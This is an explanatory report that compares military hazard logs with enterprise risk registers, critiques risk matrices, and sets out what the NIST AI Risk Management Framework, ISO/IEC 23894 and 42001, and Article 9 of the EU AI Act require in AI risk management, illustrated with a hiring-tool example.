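# Risk registers and continuous risk management in AI standards and the EU AI Act

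## What are a hazard log and a risk register, and how do they differ?

Hazard logs and risk registers are written records of what could go wrong. Safety engineers keep a hazard log for one system, such as an aircraft or an infusion pump, and use it to track each hazard from the day someone notices it until the system is retired. Companies and government agencies keep a risk register of whatever might disrupt their own plans, with a rating and a responsible person for each risk.

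Rules for artificial intelligence draw on both traditions. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, and Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act all call for an organised way to find risks, deal with them and review them. The tradition a rule follows matters because people who keep hazard logs and people who keep risk registers start from different ideas of what a risk is.

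### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

A motorised garage door illustrates the basic terms. The door can come down while someone is standing under it. This is a hazard, a condition of the system that can lead to harm, and it exists even when nobody gets hurt. The harm is the injury. The risk is the combination of the injury's probability and its severity, which is also how the AI Act defines risk.

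Adding a light beam across the opening, so that the motor stops whenever something interrupts the beam, makes an injury much less likely. An injury is still possible, because the sensor can fail and a toddler's hand can pass under the beam. This remaining risk is called the residual risk. The hazard also remains, because the door is as heavy as before, and removing it would require a different door.

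### The hazard log

For a precise public specification of a hazard log, the place to look is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that engineers know by its number, MIL-STD-882E. Its name for the log is "Hazard Tracking System". The Department amended the standard in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended version, Change 1, as the current one. The standard binds a contractor when a contract cites it, and the log belongs to the minimum that then applies. The 2012 text requires at least eight kinds of data:

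1. identified hazards;
2. associated mishaps, "mishap" being the military word for the harmful event;
3. risk assessments, of which there are three sorts: the *initial* risk, a fixed baseline from the first assessment; the *target* risk, which the programme manager plans to reach; and the *event* risk, which applies to one configuration during one occasion such as a field test;
4. identified risk mitigation measures, meaning the options engineers thought of;
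5. selected mitigation measures, meaning the ones they chose;
6. hazard status;
7. verification of risk reductions;
8. risk acceptances.

Because fields 4 and 5 are separate, an investigator who reads the log after an accident can see which safer options the team considered and rejected. The investigator may well work for the customer, since the contractor and the government must both have access to the log.

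A contract can require more information in each entry. In the conference talk *MIL-STD-882E*, defence consultant Thacker (2012) lists the optional items, including the causal factor, the hardware or software version the entry applies to, the person who has to act, and a running history of the entry. Thacker also recommends writing each hazard as a source, a mechanism and an outcome, as in a laceration (outcome) from bare skin touching (mechanism) a sharp edge (source).

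System safety specialists treat this record-keeping as essential. Reviewers examined 31 other standards that might replace MIL-STD-882E and identified ten elements that any replacement must contain, including the hazard-tracking fields and formal risk acceptance, according to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2023). The fields became mandatory with the 2012 revision, and earlier NDIA slides list them among its additions.

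The standard also requires the log to be "closed-loop". It doesn't define the term, so its meaning comes from the surrounding rules. An entry stays open until someone has checked that the fix works and the right authority has accepted the remaining risk. New information from the field can reopen it.

#### One entry from start to finish

Suppose a contractor is building an army truck with a motor-driven tail ramp. An engineer notices that the ramp doesn't stop for obstacles and that the driver can't see behind the truck. This goes into the hazard log as a hazard, with a soldier being crushed as the associated mishap.

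The team then makes an initial assessment. The ramp could kill someone, so the mishap falls in severity category 1, "Catastrophic". The team expects it to happen several times across the fleet, which is probability level C, "Occasional". The standard's grid assigns each pair of severity and probability a level of High, Serious, Medium or Low, and 1C is High.

The team then has to look for measures in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is to remove the hazard by changing to another design, so the team must at least consider a hand-cranked ramp. The next choices, in order, are design changes that lower the risk (a weaker motor), engineered safety features (a pressure-sensitive edge that stops the ramp), warning devices (a buzzer), and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. For mishaps as severe as this one, teams should avoid relying on that last group alone. The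 log records each option with an estimate of how much it would help. Suppose the team rejects the hand crank as too slow and picks the pressure-sensitive edge, with a target of 1E, which means the mishap would still be catastrophic but would now be "Improbable". That combination counts as a Medium risk. The team can't use a sixth probability level, "Eliminated", because it applies only when the hazard itself is gone.

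Verification means checking whether the contractor fitted the edge and whether the edge stops the ramp. Both results go into the log, along with the tests that support them.

An authority must formally accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to the ramp. The 2012 standard leaves the choice of that authority to a separate Department instruction, 5000.02. Change 1, as quoted in AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, refers more generally to the 5000 series of instructions. For High and Serious risks, a user representative of equal rank to the person accepting the risk must formally agree first. If the army wants to try out the trucks before the pressure edges arrive, that trial carries its own High risk and needs its own acceptance.

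One winter after the trucks go into service, ice jams the edges. The programme office, which must maintain the log for the whole life of the system, receives mishap reports and raises the probability by one level, to "Remote". The pair is now 1D, which is Serious, so someone with the authority to accept the risk must do so again, this time with the agreement of the users' representative. New software, new users or a new mission for the truck can trigger the same review, and the standard requires procedures to ensure that safety staff hear about such changes.

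### The risk register

A register begins somewhere else. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report numbered IR 8286r1, take their definition of risk from a US budget circular: "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO's general standards on risk use the same broad definition. Nothing in it mentions harm, and an effect on objectives can be a welcome one. ("Enterprise risk management" is the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks together, from the top.)

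Their template has twelve columns. The right-hand side of this table follows one entry from the example register that Quinn and colleagues supply.

| Column | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A running number | 2 |
| Priority | Rank within the register | 1 |
| Risk description | A short scenario, with cause and effect | An outside attacker deploys ransomware and the financial systems become unavailable |
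| Risk category | A theme for grouping entries later | System and information integrity |
| Likelihood | Probability before any further response | 0.9 |
| Impact | Consequences if nobody responds further | 0.9 |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | 80% (High) |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of the response | $3.7 million |
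| Response description | What people will do | Segment the internal networks, improve backup plans |
| Risk owner | Who is accountable | A named employee, with a named backup |
| Status | Current condition | Open |

Opportunities can go into the same table. Another example entry is a plan to move the personnel department's systems to the cloud, which would save money and make the systems more reliable. Like a threat, it gets a likelihood, an impact and an owner, but the possible responses differ. An organisation can realise an opportunity, share it, enhance it, or accept it if it arises.

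The register has no column for residual risk, although Quinn and colleagues tell practitioners in the text of the report to record it in one. None of the twelve columns is for evidence either. Quinn and colleagues do want a competent assessor to confirm that the chosen measures work, and they suggest putting assumptions, decisions and dates in a separate "risk detail record" to keep the register short. The organisation decides whether to keep that record.

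The register is short because it has to be passed up through the organisation. Each important computer system has one, and risk officers at the next level up collect them. They group similar risks and put the ratings on a common scale, since a "high" in one business unit may be a "moderate" in another. They then decide which risks matter at their own level and which to pass upward. At the top, the risks are combined in an enterprise risk register, which lists cybersecurity alongside other risks, such as a shortage of staff as people retire. This register has three impact columns instead of one, covering effects on finances, reputation and the organisation's mission. Staff shortages and data breaches are hard to compare, so people often express all impacts in money. Senior managers can adjust the ratings using their own judgement. They work from an even shorter list, the enterprise risk profile,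 which contains only the most significant risks in order of priority.

*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision of NIST's SP 800-221 published in October, extends this scheme beyond cybersecurity to information technology in general, with registers again feeding the enterprise risk profile. NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), sets a comment deadline of 7 December 2026 and lists the disciplines organisations should bring together: cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, operational technology, connected devices and "super intelligence".

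That last item means AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and NIST's *Super intelligence*, the agency's page on its AI work, cites the order as the reason for the new wording. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that elsewhere the word still usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. So the draft brings AI risks in general into the enterprise register, not just those of more powerful future systems.

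### Whose loss counts

Engineers fill in a hazard log to find out whether a system can hurt people or damage things, while managers fill in a risk register to find out what threatens the organisation's objectives. The two often overlap, since a product that kills someone also threatens the objectives of the company that made it. Another entry from the NIST example shows how they can differ. A natural disaster cuts the communication lines and customers can't get through. The response type is "transfer", and the organisation pays $125,000 for insurance to cover its losses from the disruption. The entry's status is "Closed", although the insurance does not help customers get through.

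Insurance is a sensible response for the organisation, but it leaves the customers as cut off as before. It could not close an entry in a hazard log, because under MIL-STD-882E a measure has to remove the hazard or make the mishap less likely or less severe, and insurance does none of these.

Risk registers can include harm to people. Quinn and colleagues define cybersecurity risk to include effects on individuals and other organisations, and a manager can enter "our product injures a user" as a risk. But when that risk is reported up to the board, the injury has to be classified under finances, reputation or mission, so senior managers see the lawsuit and the press coverage instead.

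Hazard logs have their own gaps. The military definition of a mishap covers death, injury, illness, and damage to property or the environment. An AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants causes none of these, so an engineer who applied the definition strictly would have no hazard to record. A log also covers only one system, so it gives a board little help in deciding which of its products needs money first.

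### Likelihood times severity

People usually rank the entries in both records by combining likelihood with severity. If they have good numbers, they can multiply the two. For example, a mishap that has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000. Most people don't have good numbers, so they sort likelihood and severity into a few bands and read the rating off a grid called a risk matrix.

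Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that they can rank risks in the wrong order. To see how, let probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, divide each scale into five equal bands numbered 1 to 5, and let the score be the product of the two band numbers.

- Hazard A has probability 0.39 and severity 0.39. Both values fall in band 2, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4. The expected harm is 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.152.
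- Hazard B has probability 0.05, in band 1, and severity 0.95, in band 5. The score is 1 × 5 = 5. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048.

Anyone who works down the list by score deals with B first, although A does about three times as much harm on average. Rounding to band numbers causes this because it hides that both of A's values are at the very top of their bands and B's probability is low in its band.

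Hazard B is rare and severe, while A is more frequent and milder. Cox found that matrices perform worst when severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common, as is true of many real hazards. In such cases, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%, and that two users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

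The military grid has these flaws too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's work in which the matrix of MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition, puts two leakage hazards in the wrong order. The 2012 edition replaced the cells' values of 1 to 20 with codes such as 1A, but the grid is still coarse. "Medium" covers both a catastrophic mishap with a probability below one in a million and a negligible injury that happens often.

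Matrices have defenders because they are quick, and people without statistical training can use them and argue about the result. The risk practitioner Talbot points out that Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, not abandoning them. Talbot also objects that the consequence table in Cox's article is a poor example. Ranking B above A isn't always a mistake, because an organisation may dread a rare catastrophe more than its expected harm would suggest. It can legitimately give severity more weight for that reason, provided it does so deliberately and records the decision.

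Whether a risk matrix is precise enough depends largely on what the rating is for. In the tail ramp case, the army used the grid mostly to determine how much agreement it needed before accepting the risk. A rough sorting can do that adequately if few hazards fall near the boundary between categories. Dividing a budget among forty entries requires much finer distinctions, and Cox argues that a matrix's categories can't support that kind of decision.

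The Department of Defense and Quinn and colleagues both prefer numbers based on real data where they are available, but for software they mostly aren't. MIL-STD-882E states that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine at best and can't be derived from historical data. Engineers therefore rate software by severity and by how much control it has over the equipment, from fully autonomous down to no safety impact. The combination determines how much checking the software needs, rather than measuring its risk. Autonomous software that could cause a death requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the team skips any of this, the software's contribution to risk is logged as High, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. Developers of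 an AI system in that category would probably struggle most with the code analysis, because the system's behaviour comes largely from training and an analyst couldn't explain it by reading the code.

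## What do the NIST framework and the ISO standards ask organisations to record?

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The agency's page on it, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes a voluntary tool for managing risks to individuals, organisations and society. These risks clearly include an AI system unfairly rejecting job applicants, which a strict military hazard log would not include.

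### The four functions

The framework's Core lists 72 outcomes in 19 categories, by the count of the legal publisher JD Supra. The outcomes fall under four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and culture; *Map* covers the system's context and possible effects; *Measure* covers testing and tracking; and *Manage* covers decisions about what to do. Organisations can take the functions in almost any order and, according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), may select only some of the outcomes. The companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome.

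### One risk from Map to Manage

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applications for employers. A developer suspects it will mark down people with career gaps, many of whom were looking after children.

Map 1.1 asks the company to document the tool's purpose, its expected users and settings, the relevant laws, its possible effects on people and the assumptions behind these. One assumption might be that a recruiter reads every application, whatever its rank. If recruiters later stop doing that, the career-gap penalty does more harm, and someone who reads the recorded assumption may notice the change.

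Under Map 5.1, the company should then record the likelihood and magnitude of each effect, good or bad. It can draw on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. The *Govern* chapter of NIST's Playbook describes the typical method as multiplying impact by likelihood or combining them on a scale such as red-amber-green. The ranking errors that Cox found in risk matrices can therefore occur with these methods too. By the end of Map, the company should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the tool.

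Under Measure 1.1, the company chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks. It can submit pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap and compare their ranks, but it can't easily count the people who never apply because they have heard that software will judge them. The company has to document any risk that it "will not – or cannot" measure. The words "will not" are generous, since they allow a company to leave a measurable risk unmeasured as long as it records that it has done so.

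Under Measure 3.1, the company needs people, methods and documentation for tracking risks over time, including ones that emerge only in real use. The discouraged applicants fall under Measure 3.2, where organisations need only *consider* ways to track risks that have no usable metric. The Playbook's suggestions, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.2* reproduces, include bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting faults, and a way to contest faulty outputs. Both depend on people who have dealt with the tool, so they would probably miss those who stayed away.

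Under Manage 1.2, the company ranks the documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. Manage 1.3 calls for a planned and documented response only to the risks that the company considers high priority, which it can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. Retraining the model to ignore career gaps would mitigate the risk. The company could also transfer risk through a contract clause that makes employers liable for discrimination claims, but like the insurance in NIST's example register, the clause would protect only the company. For such transfers, NIST's *Manage*, another Playbook chapter, suggests reviewing insurance policies, warranties and contracts.

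Manage 1.4 deals with residual risk, which the Core defines as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this excludes whatever remains of a risk after a partial fix. The Playbook is a little broader and tells organisations to note risks that they have accepted, transferred or mitigated only minimally. Manage 1.4 covers only residual risks to those who acquire the system and to its end users, in this case employers and recruiters, so it leaves out rejected applicants. Measure 3.3 does include applicants, because it calls for a way for affected communities to report problems and appeal against results.

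A year after release, an employer notices that the tool also marks down people who studied at evening colleges, which nobody had foreseen. Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to previously unknown risks. Manage 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to bypass or switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for assigned responsibility for doing so. The Playbook's grounds for switching off a system include a risk above the tolerance that the company set for itself under Map 1.5, and a problem that the company does not have the means to fix. Afterwards, the company should look for the root cause, preserve material for investigators and set criteria for putting the system back into service.

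Manage 4.1 requires a plan for monitoring the system after release, covering user feedback, appeals, incident response and changes to the system. Manage 4.3 adds that the organisation should track incidents and errors and tell the people affected. NIST suggests two databases for this. One holds reported errors, near misses and incidents, with the date, the number of reports, the severity and the response. The other records every change to the system, the reason for it, and how staff made, tested and deployed it.

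Practice in this area is still unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's announcement of the resulting report, lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as matters for further work.

### A register in pieces

The Core doesn't mention a risk register, and neither do the Playbook's chapters on Govern and Manage, where a reader would most expect one. The closest thing is the inventory in Govern 1.6, which lists AI systems, with their documentation, incident plans and contact names, rather than risks.

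The NIST framework spreads much of what a hazard log holds in one entry over several records. For the career-gap penalty, likelihood and magnitude are in the Map documentation and the test results are in the Measure documentation. The residual risk goes into a "risk response plan", complaints go into the incident database, and the retraining goes into the change database. NIST also suggests documenting the alternative approaches a team evaluated, as a hazard log does, but for the system as a whole rather than for each risk. The Playbook recommends a secure repository for risk management documents, but it doesn't call for a common entry that connects them. If complaints show that the penalty has come back after an update, somebody has to remember which earlier decision to accept the risk needs review.

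An organisation can close this gap by keeping a register anyway, as NIST's own guidance on enterprise risk assumes it will.

### The revision under way

NIST promised in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) to complete a formal review by 2028, but it has already started a revision. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a later addition to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST says on the framework's page that it is revising version 1.0, but gives no draft or date. It will update the Playbook once the framework is finished.

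The instruction is more likely to affect Govern 3, which is about workforce diversity, than the record-keeping. None of the outcomes in the job-application example refers to the three themes. NIST has extended the framework through "profiles", which adapt it to a particular field. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

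### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000:2018 is the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general risk management guideline, meant for any organisation and any kind of risk. It defines risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An organisation first sets the scope and its criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, treats them, and monitors the outcome. Treatment can mean removing the source of a risk, changing its likelihood or consequences, sharing it through contracts and insurance, or taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity. According to a passage of the guideline quoted by Unified Compliance, a database of compliance rules, decision-makers should know how much risk remains after treatment, and the organisation should document the remaining risk and keep it under review.

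ISO/IEC 23894:2023, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), follows the order of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. Its annexes list objectives that an organisation might have for its AI, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and common sources of risk, such as poor training data and a high degree of automation. They also match the steps of risk management to the stages of an AI system's life.

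ISO defines risk in relation to an organisation's objectives, so the choice of objectives affects what counts as a risk. The software company would treat an unfair ranking as a risk in its own right if fairness were one of its objectives, but only as a possible cause of lost customers and lawsuits if its sole objective were to sell the tool. Under the guidance, organisations should consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the business, which discourages the narrower reading. But organisations still choose their own objectives, which is one reason the EU commissioned its own standard.

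ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that the record of a risk assessment identify the system and its intended use, the method, the people who carried out the assessment and the date. After release, the organisation should gather information about its own system and similar ones and check whether it has missed a risk. The standard contains no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it.

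### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 does contain requirements. It specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and recurring routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. The software company would have to do the following:

1. **Risk assessment.** It sets criteria for acceptable AI risks and rates its own risks against them.
2. **Risk treatment.** It chooses controls, the standard's word for measures, and compares them with a reference list of 38 in an annex. It then writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.
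3. **Impact assessment.** It examines what the system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including under foreseeable misuse, and takes the results into account in the risk assessment.

The third step partly makes up for ISO's definition of risk, because the company has to consider the rejected applicants even if the harm to them affects none of its objectives. But the standard sets no level of harm at which the company must withdraw the tool.

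The company must keep records of the assessment results and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes come up. Internal auditors check whether it follows the standard and its own rules, and top management periodically reviews the whole system. When either finds a failure, the company must correct it and record the correction. The standard prescribes no format, so the company could use a hazard log, a risk register or a folder of reports.

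Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems. Auditors first study the company's documents, then check whether staff work as the documents describe. They normally return every year and repeat the full audit after three years.

A certificate attests that the organisation's management system meets the standard, within a stated scope and on the evidence the auditors sampled. It doesn't attest that the ranking tool is fair or that any other product is safe. The scope may not include the tool, so an employer thinking of buying it should read the scope statement and ask to see the statement of applicability. The auditors can object if the organisation ignores its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard sets no threshold of its own for how much unfairness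 is acceptable.

### The three side by side

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Individuals, organisations and society | The organisation's objectives, with advice to consider people and societies | The organisation's objectives, plus people and societies through the impact assessment |
| What goes on record | Context, effects, test results, responses, residual risk, incidents (all voluntary) | Each assessment and the remaining risk (recommended) | Risk and impact assessments, treatment plan, statement of applicability, audits and reviews (required for conformity) |
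| What triggers an update | Reviews at a frequency the organisation chooses, new risks, incidents | Monitoring and new information, including from the field | Planned intervals, significant changes, failures |
| Who checks | Internal experts who weren't front-line developers, independent assessors, or both | Whoever the organisation appoints | Internal auditors, and outside auditors if it wants a certificate |

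### Flexibility and paper compliance

NIST leaves so much open on purpose. It says the Playbook is not a "one-size-fits-all resource" and doesn't expect users to review every suggestion. A bank with hundreds of credit models and a ten-person firm with one chatbot could hardly fill in the same forms. The bank can build on its existing rules for checking models, while the small firm might begin with an incident response plan, which the Playbook mentions as an option for organisations without a full governance programme. A fixed template could also tempt people to invent numbers for risks that nobody knows how to measure. The framework is voluntary, so fewer organisations might use it if it demanded more.

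The same openness lets an organisation pick the easy outcomes and say it follows the NIST framework. *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF* (2026), a series by the AI software vendor Airia, warns that Govern, Map and Measure can all be "wrong quietly" for a long time before an outsider notices. Its example of "theater" is a bias test that a company runs once, on demonstration data, when it selects a model. Airia says real testing uses the company's production data, happens regularly and leaves a history that includes the bad results. Either kind of test would fit the wording of Measure 2.11, which asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

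Consultants try to fix this by specifying evidence for each outcome. RockCyber's *AI Governance Playbook* treats executive responsibility under Govern 2.3 as done when a written charter names the executive and the board's minutes record the decision. Airia and RockCyber both sell services, so they benefit if the framework looks inadequate on its own, but its wording supports them on this point. Minutes can prove that a board appointed someone, but they are little evidence of whether that person would ever stop a release.

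ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave out a control from the reference list, but the company must record why, and an auditor can question the reason. The NIST Core has a similar rule only for risks and characteristics that go unmeasured. An organisation that doesn't track risks at all, or has no plan for switching a system off, doesn't have to record the omission.

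## What does Article 9 of the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act gives a company that sells its applicant-ranking tool in the EU less freedom than NIST and ISO do. Software that filters job applications is high-risk under the Act, and Article 9 requires the provider to set up, document and maintain a risk management system for it. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces from the official text in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpone the date on which Article 9 starts to apply but do not change its wording.

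### Dates and systems

Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, gives examples of the Annex III uses (employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure) and of the products (medical devices, toys and lifts). Machinery no longer falls directly under Article 9. Its makers will instead meet the AI requirements through the EU's machinery regulation, under rules due by 2 August 2028.

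The Commission can also narrow Article 9 for other products where existing safety law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

Systems already on the market when Article 9 starts to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A ranking tool released to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

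### The four steps

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official consolidated text, describes a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the system's entire life, with regular reviews and updates. The provider has to:

- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
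- (c) evaluate other risks that come to light in post-market monitoring data;
- (d) adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified under point (a).

The ranking tool's suspected penalty for career gaps belongs under point (a). Point (b) adds cases such as a recruiter who should read every application but rejects the lowest-ranked half unread. The penalty for evening colleges, which an employer noticed only after release, belongs under point (c).

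The Act doesn't define "known" or "foreseeable". In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis of the drafts, Schuett (2023) proposes that a risk is known if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen, and the provider could find this out with reasonable effort. A harm recorded in a public incident database would count as known even if nobody at the company had read the entry. For foreseeable risks, Schuett suggests as a rule of thumb that the greater the possible harm, the harder the provider has to look. Article 9 doesn't say how often to repeat the steps. Schuett considers two rounds the bare minimum, one during development and one before deployment.

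### Measures and tests

Paragraph 5 puts the measures in an order similar to the one for the army truck's ramp. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it then adds controls for risks it can't eliminate. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

The software company might retrain its model to ignore career gaps, prevent applications from being rejected before anyone has opened them, and warn employers about the remaining weaknesses. It has to consider what those employers are likely to know, because a warning full of statistics won't help a personnel department that has no statistician.

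The provider must also consider how its measures interact with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and human oversight. Checking a model for ethnic bias, for example, may require data on people's ethnicity, which creates a privacy risk. The Digital Omnibus permits this use of sensitive data only when other data would be inadequate, and the provider must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

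Testing must take place before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppose the company uses 2,000 pairs of applications in its career-gap test. If the tool is unbiased, the application with the gap should rank lower in about half of the pairs. The team sets a limit of 52% before it runs the test. If the result is 57%, the tool fails, and the team can't raise the limit to 60% afterwards to make it pass.

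The provider still chooses the metric, and a model can pass one fairness test while failing another. The draft Schuett analysed referred to "preliminarily defined" metrics, which Schuett took as a sign that providers might have to revise them. The final wording makes it clearer that providers must choose the metric before they see the result.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

The measures must reduce the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The overall judgement matters because small risks that are tolerable individually can add up to too much. The phrase doesn't specify who decides, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible for compliance, so the judgement falls to the provider. For hiring tools, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check before release, so no outsider has to review its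 decision at that stage.

In Schuett's view, deciding whether a risk is acceptable means weighing it against the benefits, within limits. The Act protects people's health, safety and rights, so a provider can't simply apply its own appetite for risk. Schuett concludes that a provider must stop development and deployment if it can't reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level.

Legal scholars disagree about whether providers may consider cost when deciding how far to reduce risks. If a redesign would cost €500,000 and prevent harm worth €100,000, those who favour a cost-benefit test would let the provider skip it. They point out that lawmakers dropped the original proposal's demand to reduce risks "as far as possible", and that supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims. The opposing argument is that the new phrase "technically feasible" refers to engineering, not money, and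 that lawmakers didn't adopt Parliament's proposal to put a reasonableness test into paragraph 5. The stricter reading fits the wording on design better, while "where appropriate" leaves more room to consider cost for controls. In either case, the calculation is hard for discrimination because the harm has no agreed monetary value.

### Does a provider have to act on misuse?

Point (d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use. Misuse falls under point (b) and post-market findings under point (c). Taken literally, this means the software company must evaluate the danger from recruiters who reject applications unread but doesn't have to address it.

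Repeating the steps closes most of this gap for post-market findings. Once monitoring has shown that the tool marks down evening-college graduates in normal use, the risk is known, and the next round of step (a) must include it. Repetition doesn't bring risks from misuse into step (a), because misuse is not intended use, however well known it becomes.

Paragraph 5(a) supports a wider duty, because it calls for eliminating or reducing risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", without singling out point (a). A provider could object that paragraph 5 only explains how to choose the measures that point (d) requires, so it can't add new risks to the list. A weaker objection is that only point (a) mentions identification, so a risk that is "identified and evaluated" must have passed through (a). But nobody can evaluate a risk under any point without identifying it first.

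Other parts of the Act make that objection hard to sustain. Under Recital 65, in the Act's introductory explanatory text, measures against foreseeable misuse need not include additional training of the system. That exemption would be pointless if providers didn't have to take any measures. Article 14 requires human oversight that aims to minimise risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A provider would also struggle to call the *overall* residual risk acceptable while ignoring a common way of misusing its product.

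The reference to point (a) was not in the 2021 proposal, and Schuett assumed that providers would have to manage even unforeseeable misuse once monitoring data revealed it. The reference is probably a drafting error, and a provider would be unwise to rely on it. Official guidance may take a while, since the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

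### Risks that a provider can't reduce

Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed this limit, and Schuett observed that it would narrow providers' responsibility. Some limit makes sense because the software company can't control how an employer conducts interviews, and employers have their own duties as deployers.

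Taken literally, however, paragraph 3 perversely excludes risks that a provider can't reduce. If neither a redesign nor better information would win back the applicants whom the tool scares off, Article 9 doesn't cover that risk, and nobody has to judge whether it is acceptable. A provider could therefore carry on despite a grave risk that it can't reduce at all, but would have to stop if it could reduce the risk slightly and too much of it remained.

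In practice, Article 9(3) should exclude few risks, because "technical information" is broad and a clear warning to deployers reduces many risks at least a little. The provider also has to analyse a risk before it can know that nothing would reduce it. But Article 9 doesn't expressly require the provider to record which risks it excluded under paragraph 3, or why.

### Linked duties and fines

Several other articles of the Act determine where the results of risk management go and what happens when something goes wrong.

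| Provision | What the provider must do | Connection with Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11, technical documentation | Show authorities that the system complies | Includes a detailed description of the risk management system |
| Article 17, quality management | Maintain written policies and procedures for compliance | Covers risk management, monitoring and incident reporting |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Supplies the findings for step (c) |
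| Article 20, corrective action | Immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the rules | Applies when a residual risk turns out to be unacceptable, since that breaches Article 9 |
| Article 73, serious incidents | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days at most, and investigate | The investigation includes a risk assessment of the incident |

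A "serious incident" can be a death, a serious injury, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool would qualify. The reporting deadline is shorter for deaths (10 days) and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure (two days).

Monitoring must follow a plan that is part of the technical documentation. *Recital 155* calls monitoring key to dealing with systems that keep learning after release, since their risks can change without anyone installing an update. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan. If it publishes on that date, providers of hiring tools will have three months to apply the guidance.

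A provider that breaches Article 9 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Article 99* sets this maximum for breaches of the provider obligations in Article 16, which include complying with Article 9. Many websites give the wrong figure. The maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited practices, and the €20 million or 4% in Schuett's article comes from the 2021 proposal.

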